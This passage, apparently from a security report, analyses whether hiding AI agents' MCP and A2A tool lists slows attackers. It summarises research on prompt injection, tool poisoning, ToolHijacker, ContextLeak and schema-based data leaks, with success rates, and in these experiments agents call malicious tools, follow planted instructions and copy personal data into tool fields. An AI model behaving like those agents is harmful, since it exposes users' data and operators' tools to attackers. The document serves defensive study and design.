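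For those agents, Microsoft relies on checking their actions before they take them. In a January account of its Defender security software, Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker who questions a public support chatbot to learn its tools and data sources, and calls this "capability reconnaissance". Before a Copilot Studio agent uses any tool or searches its knowledge, it sends Defender the planned action, the inputs and the context. Defender can then block actions that result from the probing. Microsoft also introduced, as a public preview, a feature that lets companies connect another provider's monitor, or their own, in the same way.

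This check may come too late to stop the disclosure, because a model can describe its tools without calling any of them. In Zenity's demonstration, the check could have acted before the list reached the attacker, since the agent had to call its email tool to send it. Microsoft gives no figures for how often Defender catches such attempts or blocks legitimate requests by mistake.

Zenity Labs also advises builders to specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent by email. That would work for an agent that serves a company's own staff, but the tent company's support agent has to accept email from people who have never written before, and an attacker can be one of them.

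## Experiments: how much knowledge of the tools helps an attacker

Records of real attacks can show that attackers used a tool's name, but not whether they would have failed without it. Researchers can test this by running the same attack on the same agent, once with the tool list available to the attacker and once without, and comparing the attack success rates (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal). Few have made this comparison. Most decide in advance what the attacker knows and measure how well the attack works, so a high success rate may reveal little about how much the list helped.

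### Two direct comparisons

Zang, Wang and colleagues came closest to the ideal test in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026). They tried to copy the data behind one of an agent's tools, such as a set of clinical guidelines, by asking the agent ordinary-looking questions and collecting its answers. This is difficult because the agent, not the attacker, decides which tool to use. If the attacker asks a support agent about refund rules, the agent may search the product FAQ instead of the refund policy, and the attacker then collects the wrong records.

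The informed attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, without their names or arguments, and could word questions to steer the agent away from those tools. The uninformed attacker made up descriptions of other tools the agent might have and used those instead. Across six datasets, the informed attacker recovered an average of 74.3% of the records, compared with 66.3% for the uninformed attacker.

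Having the real descriptions therefore added eight percentage points, and an attacker who had to guess them still got about nine-tenths as many records as one who had them. Both attackers knew roughly what the target tool did, which a company's advertising might reveal. The experiment therefore measures how much the rest of the list helps an attacker, but not how much it helps to learn that the agent has something worth stealing.

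*ToolTweak* (2025) reports a gain of similar size for a different attack, in which the attacker publishes a tool and rewords its name and description until agents prefer it to competing tools. An agent using a DeepSeek model chose the attacker's tool about 73% of the time when the attacker could see one tool, and 81.6% when the attacker could see them all.

Guesses probably work well here because many tools are conventional, but both averages combine common and unusual tools. Neither experiment tests directing an agent to another server's tools by name, as Invariant Labs did with WhatsApp.

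### Knowing the victim's name

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an older and better-known test of how much it helps an attacker to know the names of people and models. The paper simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, which together have 74 tools and 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a day's appointments. The attacker plants a prompt injection in something that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. Pairing user tasks with attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker, gives 629 test cases. A program checks the resulting accounts, messages and files to decide whether the attack worked, because the planted text might also mislead a language model acting as judge.

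Researchers still use these settings. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran them on 13 models from six providers.

For the knowledge test, Debenedetti and colleagues varied how the planted text addressed the model, GPT-4o, and its user. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) later made the same comparison for attacks that steal personal data:

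| How the text addresses its target | AgentDojo, 2024 | Personal-data attacks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Correct user name | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model name | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both names correct | 47.7% | 16.79% |
| Wrong user name | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model name | 23.7% | 11.1% |

In 2024, the correct names added only 1.9 points to the success rate, while one wrong name cut it roughly in half. An attacker who didn't know the names could leave them out and lose almost nothing. In 2025, the gain was larger, 4.1 points on a much lower base, and wrong guesses did less harm.

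If tool names work the same way, an attacker who doesn't know them would do better to describe the desired action than to guess a name. Neither study tested this, although AgentDojo could support such a test because it lists the tool calls that would achieve each attacker goal. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knew the tools could name them in the planted text, but their published comparison varies only the names of the user and the model.

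*APEX-Harm* (2026), which tests agents in shared professional workspaces, varies whether the attacker knows keywords from the agent's task. An attacker who knows them can give a planted file a name that suits the task, and this generally raised the success rate. In another comparison, the better-informed attackers knew the user's whole request and had watched the agent work once before, so they could put their text in an existing file that the agent would read. They succeeded less often than the less-informed attackers, who created new files. Knowledge of the target seems to help only if the attacker has a good way to use it.

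### Attacks written with the full list in hand

In two large benchmarks of attacks on MCP, the attacker starts with extensive knowledge. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool poisoning on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each of its 1,348 test cases pairs an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool, whose description tries to make the agent misuse one of the server's legitimate tools. An attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the legitimate tool and never the poisoned one.

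Across 20 model settings the average success rate was 36.5%. The lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning switched off, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even the model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

Each of these attacks depends on a real tool. The language models that helped write them received the target server's complete tool list and instructions to choose a harmful action that one of the tools could perform. The researchers still had to check the results by hand for mistakes, such as attempts to change arguments that didn't exist. An attacker without the list would presumably make more of these mistakes.

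The most successful attack design, with a 46.7% success rate, changed an argument in a tool call that the user wanted, as when Invariant Labs redirected an email. The attacker has to know that the argument exists, but anybody could guess that an email tool takes a recipient.

One MCPTox result doesn't show how much the tool list helps an attacker, even though it looks like a comparison with an uninformed one. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark, and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the purpose-built descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that the InjecAgent instructions belong in the result of a tool call and don't specify when the agent should act.

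The exact rates also depend on how the benchmark words its tools. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that changes in wording shifted the success rate much more on MCPTox than on AgentDojo.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested 12 types of attack on ten models, using 25 servers and 304 legitimate tools. The average success rate over 2,000 test cases was 40.35%, with individual models between 19.74% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 60.94% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The attacks differ widely in what the attacker has to know:

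| Attack | Average success | Knowledge of real tools |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious tool asks for information it doesn't need | 76.50% | None |
| A malicious tool refers the agent to a second one, which asks for such information | 53.75% | None |
| A malicious tool returns an instruction, disguised as a user's message or an error | 39.21% to 45.69% | A tool that can do the damage |
| A tool description contains an instruction | 20.21% alone; 52.86% to 56.07% with a disguised instruction in the result | A description to copy, and a tool that can do the damage |
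| Retrieved data contains an instruction | 20.00% | A tool that can do the damage |
| A malicious tool copies a real tool's description and adds praise | 30.38% to 42.50% | The real tool's description and, in two of three versions, a tool that can do the damage |
| A malicious tool has almost the same name as a real one | 14.62% | The real tool's name, and a tool that can do the damage |

The most successful attack, a tool that asked for unneeded information, required no knowledge of the tools, while imitating a real tool's name worked least well. These results don't show that knowledge is useless, because the imitation had to compete with the original, whereas the other tool had no legitimate rival in its test. When a copy competing with the original made the same request for unneeded information, success fell from 76.5% to 42.5%.

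Averages also hide large differences between attacks on the same model. GPT-5 followed the disguised instructions in tool results about 1% of the time or less, yet it supplied the unneeded information in 98.75% of cases. The models in both benchmarks are now more than a year old, and newer ones may have different weaknesses. Neither benchmark repeated its attacks without giving the attacker the tool list.

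### Fields that the application already has

An attacker who can't install a tool may still be able to misuse the schema of an existing one. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls only a document that the agent reads, such as a checklist or an audit note. In it, the attacker claims that the task requires certain personal details, which the agent can see but has no permission to pass on. If the agent believes this, it copies the details into an existing field of the application's own tool. The attacker therefore has to know or infer the purpose of the work and the tool's fields. Dong and colleagues note that documentation or the application's visible behaviour often reveals both.

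In every session of the main experiment, the agent's task was to prepare background material for a product offer. The agent received an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and its tool had fields that could hold all four. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four levels of privacy rule and ran each combination once on each of five models, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic.

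Half of the 120 sessions leaked at least one of the four details, and those sessions leaked 3.25 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest leak rate, 75.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Haiku's rate is a lower bound, because the researchers could recover tool arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses and counted the other ten as free of leaks. They intercepted the arguments before the calls ran, so the experiment shows what the models tried to send.

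Stricter privacy rules reduced the leaks but did not stop them. With no visible rule, 20 of 30 sessions leaked. An explicit ban on passing on the four details reduced this to 14, and a ban that expressly outranked any such document reduced it to 8. Under the strictest rule, neither DeepSeek model leaked anything, but each Claude model leaked at least once.

The study doesn't test an attacker who lacks knowledge of the tool, since the details requested in the document always matched the tool's fields. It did include sessions with empty fields and no document, which could show how much a model overshares because of the schema alone. However, Dong and colleagues break down their results by model and privacy rule, not by level of pressure. Some of the leaks may therefore be due more to the empty fields than to the attacker. If so, removing a field that a tool doesn't need would protect the data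 better than hiding the field from strangers.

### An attacker who cannot see the tool library

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can see almost nothing of the target system. The attack, ToolHijacker, aims to make an agent choose a malicious tool whenever a user asks for a particular kind of task, such as a weather forecast. The attacker knows which task to target and can publish a tool on a platform that the agent draws from, but cannot see the other tools, the users' wording, the model, or the search program that shortlists tools for the model. So the attacker builds an imitation of the system, with invented requests and competing tools, and uses it to refine the malicious tool's description.

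The researchers tested this on eight models, with one library of 199 legitimate tools and another of 9,650. For each library, they chose seven tasks and wrote 100 versions of each request. Average success rates ranged from 70% to 100%, depending on the model, the library and which of two methods produced the description. Against GPT-4o, the better method succeeded 96.43% of the time with the small library and 85.14% with the large one. Simpler handwritten attacks succeeded at most 32.14% of the time.

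There was no comparison with an attacker who could see the library. Where the blind attack already succeeded more than 95% of the time, seeing it could have added very little. There was more room for improvement with the larger library.

The attack works less well when the imitation is poor. When the attacker practised with only one invented competitor, the success rate fell by 16 or 50 percentage points, depending on the method, as the real shortlist grew from one tool to five. Four invented competitors were enough to prevent this drop. *ToolFlood* (2026) also notes that the attack can weaken when the attacker's practice model differs from the victim's. In Shi and colleagues' results, one method's success rate fell to 34% against one model for this reason, while the other's never fell below 70%.

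Hiding its tool list gives a company almost no protection from ToolHijacker, because the attacker never needs to read the list. Checking tools before adding them to the library would address the attack more directly.

But the attack succeeds as soon as the agent chooses the malicious tool, and the agent doesn't have to use any of the victim's other tools. ToolHijacker therefore doesn't show that guesswork would be enough for an attacker who wants the tent company's agent to look up orders with `find_order` and send them out with `send_email`. It also doesn't show whether an attacker could tell, without a list, which of a thousand agents holds customer records.

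Hiding a tool list is therefore most useful when the tools are private and the attacker wants to use them or pick a target. Even then, the eight-point difference that Zang and colleagues found suggests that hiding the list would be only a modest obstacle. By comparison, limiting GPT-4o to the tools its task required cut the attacks' success rate in AgentDojo to 7.5%.

### Collecting the list from inside

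An attacker without the tool list may also be able to get it from the agent. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed malicious tools that make an agent hand over its context as arguments: the user's request, the earlier conversation, or the list of installed tools. The attacker knows which agent product the victim uses and can experiment with another copy, but cannot see the victim's model, conversation or tools. An attack model learns to write the tools' names and descriptions by practising on 800 simulated users.

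The main test used 200 new simulated users and an agent running on the small model Qwen-3-8B. When the attacker wanted the tool list, the agent called the malicious tool for 86% of users and passed it, on average, 65% of the names of their other tools. Including the users for whom the agent never called the malicious tool, the attacker got about 56% of all the names. The user's request was easier to steal. The agent called the tool for 92% of users and, each time, passed on the request almost word for word.

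The researchers adapted earlier attacks as baselines. One of these, ToolHijacker, got the agent to call the malicious tool for 69% of users but then obtained only 29% of the tool names, so a tool that agents readily choose is not necessarily good at extracting information from them.

The attack also worked on models that were not used in its training. With GPT-5.1, the agent called the tool for 85% of users and passed on 84% of the names. The attack was less successful when users had more tools, partly because the attack model had been trained only on users with three to five legitimate tools.

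The attack was less successful in a trial with Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had 20 tools and chose the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. This version of the attack targeted the agent's memory, so the result doesn't show how often Claude Code would reveal its tool list.

ContextLeak also partly tests background knowledge, because it varied how closely the victims resembled the practice users. The practice users came from ten fields, including email, finance and medicine. When the attacker wanted the tool list, the agent called the malicious tool for 86% of new victims from those fields and 76% of victims from other fields. With tools from a different dataset, the figures were 88% and 70%. Practising on users from the victims' fields therefore made the agent call the malicious tool more often, by 10 to 18 percentage points, but had no consistent effect on the share of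 tool names that leaked afterwards.

Jia and colleagues counted only tool names, not descriptions or schemas. A name is enough to look up a public tool, but an attacker would learn less from the name of a private one. They also didn't use the stolen lists in a further attack. ContextLeak shows that an attacker can get much of a list after planting a tool, but not how much the list would help in a later attack.

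### What each attacker knew

Five of these ten studies vary the attacker's knowledge, but only two, *ToolTweak* and the study by Zang and colleagues, vary what the attacker knows about the agent's tools.

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Comparison made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues | The target tool's general function | With and without descriptions of the other tools | 74.3% of records recovered with them, 66.3% without |
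| *ToolTweak* | One tool, or all of them | Few tools visible against all visible | Agent chose the attacker's tool about 73% of the time with one visible, 81.6% with all |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Names of the user and the model | Correct, wrong and no names | 47.7% with both correct, 45.8% with none, about 23% with one wrong |
| *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* | Names of the user and the model | Correct, wrong and no names | 16.79% with both correct, 12.69% with none, 11.1% with one wrong |
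| *APEX-Harm* | Keywords from the agent's task | With and without the keywords | Success generally higher with them |
| Wang and colleagues | The server's full tool list | No uninformed attacker | 36.5% average; 5.1% to 72.8% by model setting |
| Zhang and colleagues | From nothing to a real tool's name or description, depending on the attack | No attack repeated with less knowledge | 40.35% average; 19.74% to 60.94% by model |
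| Dong and colleagues | The purpose of the work and the tool's fields | Privacy rules of different strictness; no uninformed attacker | 50% of sessions leaked; 20.8% to 75.0% by model |
| Shi and colleagues | The target task, but not the tool library | Other attack methods; no informed attacker | 70% to 100% by model, library and method |
| Jia and colleagues | The agent product, but not the victim's tools | Familiar and unfamiliar fields of work; other attack methods | Agent called the tool for 86% of users in familiar fields and passed on 65% of tool names |

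## Which callers see which tools under the A2A and MCP rules

Honest callers need a description of a service before they can use it, so an operator can't hide the description from everybody. A2A splits the description into a public file and a fuller one for callers who have logged in. MCP has one request for the tool list, and a server can return the same list to everyone or vary it by caller.

### Public and extended Agent Cards

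A2A connects agents that may belong to different companies. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a principle called opaque execution, under which agents cooperate based on the capabilities they declare, without sharing their plans or how their tools work. An Agent Card therefore lists an agent's skills, which are the kinds of task it can do for a caller, but not the tools it uses. If the tent company's support agent used A2A, its card might list order support and refunds as skills. A stranger would learn that the agent can move money but would not see the `issue_refund` tool's name or arguments.

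The public card sits at a fixed location on the agent's domain, so any program that knows the domain can fetch it. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* gives the fields:

| Field | Contents | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and version | What the agent is | Yes |
| Interfaces | The address, connection type and protocol version for each way of reaching the agent | Yes |
| Capabilities | Optional protocol features that the agent supports | Yes |
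| Default input and output modes | The formats that the agent accepts and returns | Yes |
| Skills | An identifier, name, description and tags for each skill | Yes |
| Security schemes | How callers log in | No |
| Signatures | A way to check who issued the card | No |
| Provider, documentation and icon | Background information | No |

A caller who has logged in can request an extended card. According to *Authenticated Extended Card*, in the documentation for the A2A agent toolkit a2akit, this card can add skills, modes or metadata depending on who is calling. The developer supplies a function that receives the request and returns the card for that caller. The tent company could list only order support publicly, add refunds for customers who log in, and add stock management for its own staff.

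The extended card has the same general structure as the public one. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the request, lists the card's contents as the agent's identity, capabilities, skills, communication methods and security requirements. Google Cloud also describes a yes-or-no field that shows whether logged-in callers get a different version, so a stranger can learn that there is more to see but not what it is.

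*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post by a company that sells gateway software, reports that A2A's discovery guidance recommends protecting cards that reveal sensitive capabilities or internal addresses. cybersecurity-notes, an unofficial set of notes on the protocol, requires mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates, for any card with sensitive information, and it discourages plaintext secrets in cards. The specification itself may not require mutual TLS for these cards.

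Providers differ in how much they show callers who haven't logged in. Corti's *Agent cards* describes cards that sit at the standard public location but can be fetched only with a login token. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* describes an extended card, for callers who log in, with the same contents as the public one, so the company must be content for strangers to see all of it.

An Internet-Draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, objects that Agent Cards "expose all capabilities during discovery". Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF does not endorse it. The draft proposes signed credentials that would let an agent disclose only some of its capabilities. The objection applies to an agent that shows everyone the same complete card, but an operator can already move sensitive skills to the extended card.

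Leaving a skill off the public card doesn't stop anyone from using it. SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* explains that A2A leaves each implementer to decide which agents may use which skills. SecureW2 recommends login tokens that cover only particular skills. Without such a check, a caller who guessed that the tent company's agent handles refunds could simply ask for one.

### Tool lists after the July 2026 revision

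Before July 2026, an MCP server could change its tool list during a session, a series of requests that the server treated as belonging together. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, gives the example of a database server that first lists a tool for connecting to a database, then adds tools for running queries and listing tables once the model has called that tool.

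This worked badly because applications used sessions differently. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open from launch until the user closed the application. A client also couldn't safely reuse a tool list, since the list might be different in the next session. If a main agent passed work to 20 subagents that each needed the same ten servers, the subagents had to fetch 200 lists in total. Without sessions, the main agent can fetch ten lists and share them.

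Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which contains the current rules, says that a tool list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request. The list may change over time, for instance when the company releases a new version of the server. It may also vary with the caller's authorization, because every request includes its own credentials. The tent company's server can show `find_order` to a customer and all three tools to an employee, but it can't add `issue_refund` to the list because the customer has called `find_order`.

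The change removes one small obstacle to reconnaissance. Alexander's database server now has to list its query tools from the start and refuse to run them without an identifier from the connection tool. A stranger who can request the list no longer has to call the connection tool to see them. Probably few servers relied on the old behavior. In a sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not use the session identifier in their own code, and only 2.5% used it to track application data. But the survey did not count how many servers changed their lists during a session.

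For security reasons, maintainers removed clients' ability to list long-running tasks, which was part of an experimental feature. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, servers could not safely limit that list to the right caller without sessions. A tool list is easier to limit because the server can work out what to include from the credentials alone.

The revision also introduced a discovery request that every server must support. It returns the server's identity, the protocol versions it supports and its general capabilities, according to the Model Context Protocol change log. Callers must still send a list request to see the individual tools. If an operator puts only the tool list behind a login, someone without a login can still use the discovery request to confirm that an MCP server is there.

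Every tool list must now include two instructions for caching, which means keeping a copy for later use. The rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026):

- `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh. A list that arrives at noon with a value of 300,000 is fresh until five past twelve. If the server announces a change before then, the client should treat its copy as out of date.
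- `cacheScope` is either "public" or "private". Any client or shared gateway may store a public list and give it to any user. A cache may reuse a private list only for the same authorization, so a different login token needs a separate copy.

The rules recommend "public" for a list that is the same for everyone and "private" for one that varies by user. Neither setting controls who may call a tool. A client may keep using an expired list if it can't reach the server, so an employee who has lost permission to issue refunds may still see the refund tool for a while.

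### When a private list is cached as public

Suppose the tent company's customers and employees all connect through one gateway, a program that passes their requests to the MCP server. An employee asks for the tool list. The server checks the login and correctly returns all three tools, but a configuration mistake labels the list "public". The gateway stores it. When a customer asks for the list a minute later, the gateway may answer with the employee's copy, including `issue_refund` and the rule about the 100-euro limit.

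The server never receives the customer's request, so its logs contain no sign of the leak. The same mistake can also give employees a customer's shorter list. The company would probably discover this sooner, because employees would complain about missing tools, while a customer might not mention extra ones.

The login does not prevent this because a cache identifies a stored answer by the type of request and its parameters. Two callers who ask for the tool list send the same request, and if the answer is labeled public, the gateway may ignore the difference in their credentials. According to the caching rules, this can happen with lists from servers that require a login. The rules require servers to control access to each tool separately and not rely on the cache label alone. If the tent company follows this rule, the customer can read about `issue_refund` but can't use it.

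*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced these labels, made the cache scope mandatory because no default was safe for older servers. But a comment in the proposal's code gives "public" as the default when the label is missing. A developer who followed that comment could share a list that an older server had meant for one user. The danger is limited because such a list usually has no `ttlMs` value either, and a client should then treat it as out of date immediately.

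In the security section, McCaffrey discusses only servers that set too long a lifetime, and rates that risk as minimal. The warning about sharing between callers is in the specification, which is also more precise about who may share a copy. McCaffrey separates caches by user, while the specification separates them by authorization. This matters for an employee who has one login token for ordinary support work and another for administration.

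The official Model Context Protocol developer kit for Python avoids the problem by default. It labels every list private and gives it a lifetime of zero, so a developer has to choose to share one. The mistake is most likely where sharing the list was once correct. For example, a developer might label a list public while every user gets the same tools, then add employee-only tools a year later and forget to change the label.

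### Server cards

A server card is a short public file that lets a program find a company's MCP server when it knows only the company's domain. There was no standard way to do this before. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)*, a project description from June 2026, lists the card's contents: the server's name, version and description, its addresses, and the protocol versions it supports. The card may also link to the source code or a website.

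The accepted card format intentionally leaves out tools, although an earlier proposal included fields for tools, resources and prompts. A client has to request the tool list from the server, which can check who is asking. A company can therefore advertise that it has a server and still require a login to see the tools.

The proposal became final on October 6, 2026, and the extension entered Beta on October 27, according to *MCP server card*, a guide from Lumar, a company that checks websites. In September, Tiwari's *MCP Server Cards* (2026) still described the proposal as open and noted that the card's location had moved more than once. The accepted version reserves a location directly under the server's address but also allows other locations.

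Server cards remain optional. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* says that developers must switch on any extension themselves and that breaking changes are still possible during Beta. To become stable, an extension needs an agreed test, and a client and server that work together but were built by independent developers. Lumar describes adoption as early pilots and knows of no published measurement of it, so it's too soon to tell whether attackers use server cards.

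The main security objections concern mistakes and impersonation. A developer may put an access key or a secret default value in the card, where anyone can read it. Lumar treats this as a violation of the extension's rules and flags cards that give the address of a server on a private network. A stranger normally can't connect to such an address, but it reveals part of the company's internal layout.

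A separate IETF Internet-Draft proposes its own public file for finding MCP servers and has sections on fake files and domain hijacking. Someone who takes over a domain can direct agents to a malicious server, as could anyone who bought the expired domains that OX Security found in MCP registries. The draft includes signatures to protect the file's integrity, but they help only if clients check them against a key that the attacker cannot also replace.

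The rival draft would also let the public file contain previews of the server's tools. According to an earlier version of the draft, also at the IETF, the word "preview" makes clear that the information is only advisory. A preview would be risky for a company that filters its tool list by caller, because it could show strangers the tools the filter was meant to hide. The accepted server card avoids this particular leak.

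Even a card that lists no tools can help an attacker. Lumar's sample card describes a server for catalogue searches and "account operations", which is enough to suggest that the server is worth a closer look. Fetching a card is an ordinary web request for a file, so a stranger who only collects cards may be harder to distinguish from a search engine than the visitors the honeypots recorded, who had to complete an MCP handshake to learn anything.

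### The case for open lists

Agents can use a new service only if they can find out what it does. Tiwari compares the server card with other small files that websites publish for software, and expects clients, registries and crawlers to read it. The Model Context Protocol working group for server cards counts adoption by widely used clients and servers among its measures of success. Agents need to see the tool list for the same reason. A customer's assistant has no reason to ask the customer to log in until it knows that the tent company can track an order.

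Tool lists that anyone can read also help defenders. Censys could sort thousands of servers by apparent purpose because the servers listed their tools to anyone, and Li and Gao could look for poisoned descriptions in public servers. A company can read an outside server's descriptions before connecting an agent to it, and a registry could record the descriptions and report changes.

Checking an open tool list for poisoned descriptions is only useful if other callers get the same list. MCP lets servers vary the list by authorization, so a malicious server could show harmless descriptions to anonymous inspectors and poisoned ones to customers. An inspector would have to request the list with the same permissions as a customer's agent. Requiring servers to give every caller the same list would make inspection more reliable, but would also prevent honest servers from hiding tools that a caller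 can't use.

Security also should not depend on attackers being ignorant. Alexander applies this principle to the identifiers that replaced sessions. A user may paste a shopping basket's identifier into a chat or pass it to another agent, so a server with logins should check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. Alexander compares this to Google Docs, where a document's identifier appears in the address bar but a stranger who copies it still needs permission to open the document.

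The same is largely true of tool names, which appear in source code, documentation and agents' descriptions of themselves. If knowing the name `issue_refund` is enough to issue a refund, the tent company has to fix the check on refunds, because hiding the name would only delay the theft. But a tool's name and description reveal what an attacker could gain, whereas a document's identifier reveals little about its contents.

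For servers that have to be public, Wiz recommends requiring a login to run the tools, even if anyone can read the list. Where a login isn't practical, it advises restricting the server's permissions so that anonymous callers can't reach sensitive data or do damage. Wiz doesn't object to anonymous access itself, since many servers offer it intentionally. Requiring a login doesn't stop an attacker from emailing the tent company's support agent and getting it to run the tools.

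### The case for authenticated lists

One argument for requiring a login to see the tool list is that it makes attacks harder to plan. According to NHIMG, a trade publication on the security of software identities, an open list speeds up discovery, improves target selection and shows how an attacker could combine tools. Without the list, an attacker has to guess or find the information somewhere else. This disadvantage is often small. In the test by Zang and colleagues, the attacker missed only about a tenth of the data by guessing.

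Hiding which servers are the best targets may matter more. By Wiz's figures, an attacker who couldn't read the tool lists would have to investigate, on average, about seven of the servers that now show them to find one sensitive system. The search would be shorter if a company's name or its server card made the server's purpose obvious.

If only valuable servers required a login, the requirement would show attackers which servers to target. This is unlikely to be a serious problem at present, because about 59% of the servers counted by Zhou and colleagues required some form of authentication.

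Requiring a login also helps an operator notice probing, because the server refuses a stranger's request for the tool list and the operator can record the refusal. Misuse of an open server raises no alarm. The July 2026 revision makes these records easier to keep by requiring each web request to name its operation in a header. A gateway can therefore count or limit refused list requests without reading the rest of the message.

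A single refused request is weak evidence of an attack, since Santander Pelaez found that scanners send MCP handshakes even to hosts with no MCP server. Refused requests for private tools from a logged-in caller are stronger evidence, because background scanners don't normally have accounts.

A login restricts access only as much as the process for getting an account does. Anyone can get an account with the tent company by buying a tent peg, so if every account gets the full tool list, an attacker can read it for the price of a peg. The login therefore has to be combined with a tool list that depends on the caller's permissions. Such lists seem to have been uncommon in 2025, when a survey that NHIMG quotes found that only 18% of MCP server deployments limited access by scope in any way.

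Authenticated lists also inconvenience honest users. A shared gateway has to fetch and store a separate list for each set of permissions instead of keeping one copy for everybody. Developers need an account before they can find out whether a service is useful. These problems are minor for an internal server with a few dozen users, but more serious for a company that wants millions of assistants to find it.

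### The GraphQL precedent

Developers of web interfaces have argued about much the same question before. GraphQL, which Facebook released publicly in 2015, is a language for requesting data from a web service. A client specifies which fields it wants, such as the date and price of an order. Through a feature called introspection, a client can also request the service's schema, which lists the types of data the service holds, the fields of each type, the operations it offers, the arguments they take, and any descriptions developers have attached.

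Introspection is convenient during development because code editors use the schema to complete field names and catch mistakes, and other programs generate documentation or code from it. Introspection can also show an attacker an old administrative operation that the company forgot to remove, or a sensitive field that its app never displays.

Many operators therefore turn introspection off once a service is in use. Apollo Server, a widely used program for running GraphQL services, does this by default in production. An operator whose only client is the company's own app loses very little, because the app's developers knew the schema when they wrote its requests and the finished app doesn't need to fetch it. GitHub, by contrast, wants outside developers to use its GraphQL service, and it publishes the schema.

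Turning introspection off does not fully hide a GraphQL schema. Anyone who uses the company's website can see the requests it sends, and the code sent to the browser often contains requests for other pages too. Many GraphQL servers also respond to a misspelled field by suggesting the correct name. Security testers have automated the process of guessing common words and collecting the suggestions, which can sometimes recover a large part of a schema. Operators can switch the suggestions off, but an attacker may still be able to tell from differences in error messages whether a field exists.

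Supporters of open lists can reasonably say that this experience proves their main point. An operator who relied on a hidden schema and did not check permissions on each field would have exposed the data to anyone who guessed the field's name. But the experience also supports authenticated lists. Without introspection, an attacker needs many guesses instead of one request, which gives the operator a better chance to notice. The guesses may also miss an unusual field that no public page uses, which could be the one the attacker most wants.

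GraphQL operators can switch off introspection because a finished app can work without it, since a developer has already decided what the app will request. An AI agent decides what to request while it works, so it needs the tool descriptions then. An MCP operator can therefore restrict who gets the tool list, but can't switch it off for the agents that use it.

The distinction between GitHub and a company with a private app still applies. If the tent company's own support agent is the only client of its MCP server, the company loses almost nothing by requiring a login to see the list. If it wants customers' assistants to find the server and track orders, it has good reason to show strangers a description of order tracking, but it can leave out the refund tool.

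As with GraphQL, attackers can also learn about a hidden MCP tool indirectly. They can question an agent that uses the tool, much as a GraphQL attacker watches the company's app, or they can try likely names and compare the errors. If the server returns "unknown tool" for an invented name but "not permitted" for a hidden one, the attacker learns that the hidden tool exists. Returning "unknown tool" in both cases prevents this, although it may confuse a legitimate agent that has just lost its permission.

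Error messages are a harder problem for MCP than for GraphQL, because agents depend on them. Under the specification, clients should pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. The sample error in the specification is a message that a departure date must be in the future. The same message would show an attacker what the tool accepts. A server can reduce this risk by checking permission before arguments, so that callers without access get no help correcting their requests. The specification also requires servers to limit how often callers can invoke tools, which slows down anyone working through a list of guesses.

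## Giving each caller and task fewer tools

An operator who has to publish a tool list can still shorten it. A server can leave out the tools a caller has no permission to use. An application can give its agent only the tools the current task needs, or it can keep every tool available but load each description only when the model searches for it. All three show the model fewer tools, but they differ in how they affect a stranger who is planning an attack and a hijacked agent, meaning one that is already following an attacker's instructions.

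| Measure | Does it hide tools from an outside attacker? | Does it limit a hijacked agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by the caller's permissions | Yes, if the attacker lacks those permissions | Only if the server also refuses the calls |
| Limiting tools to the task | Not from anyone who can query the server directly, though an agent can reveal only the tools it has | Yes, if something blocks calls to the other tools |
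| Loading on demand | No | No, because the agent can search for the rest |

Limits by role and by task work together. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, uses an agent's role to limit what it may ever do and its current task to set a tighter limit at each step. The tent company's agent might have a role that includes refunds but receive `issue_refund` only for the step that pays one.

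### GitHub's tool groups and filtered lists

GitHub, the code-hosting service, has an official MCP server that agents use to read code, manage issues and propose changes. It sorts its tools into groups called toolsets. According to Glama's *Server Configuration Guide*, a copy of GitHub's documentation, the server offers five toolsets by default: context, issues, pull requests, repositories and users. Users can add other toolsets and switch individual tools on or off. GitHub (2025) gives the example of a user who enables the pull-request toolset and adds two tools from other toolsets, `issue_write` and `get_file_contents`. In read-only mode, the server offers only tools that don't change anything.

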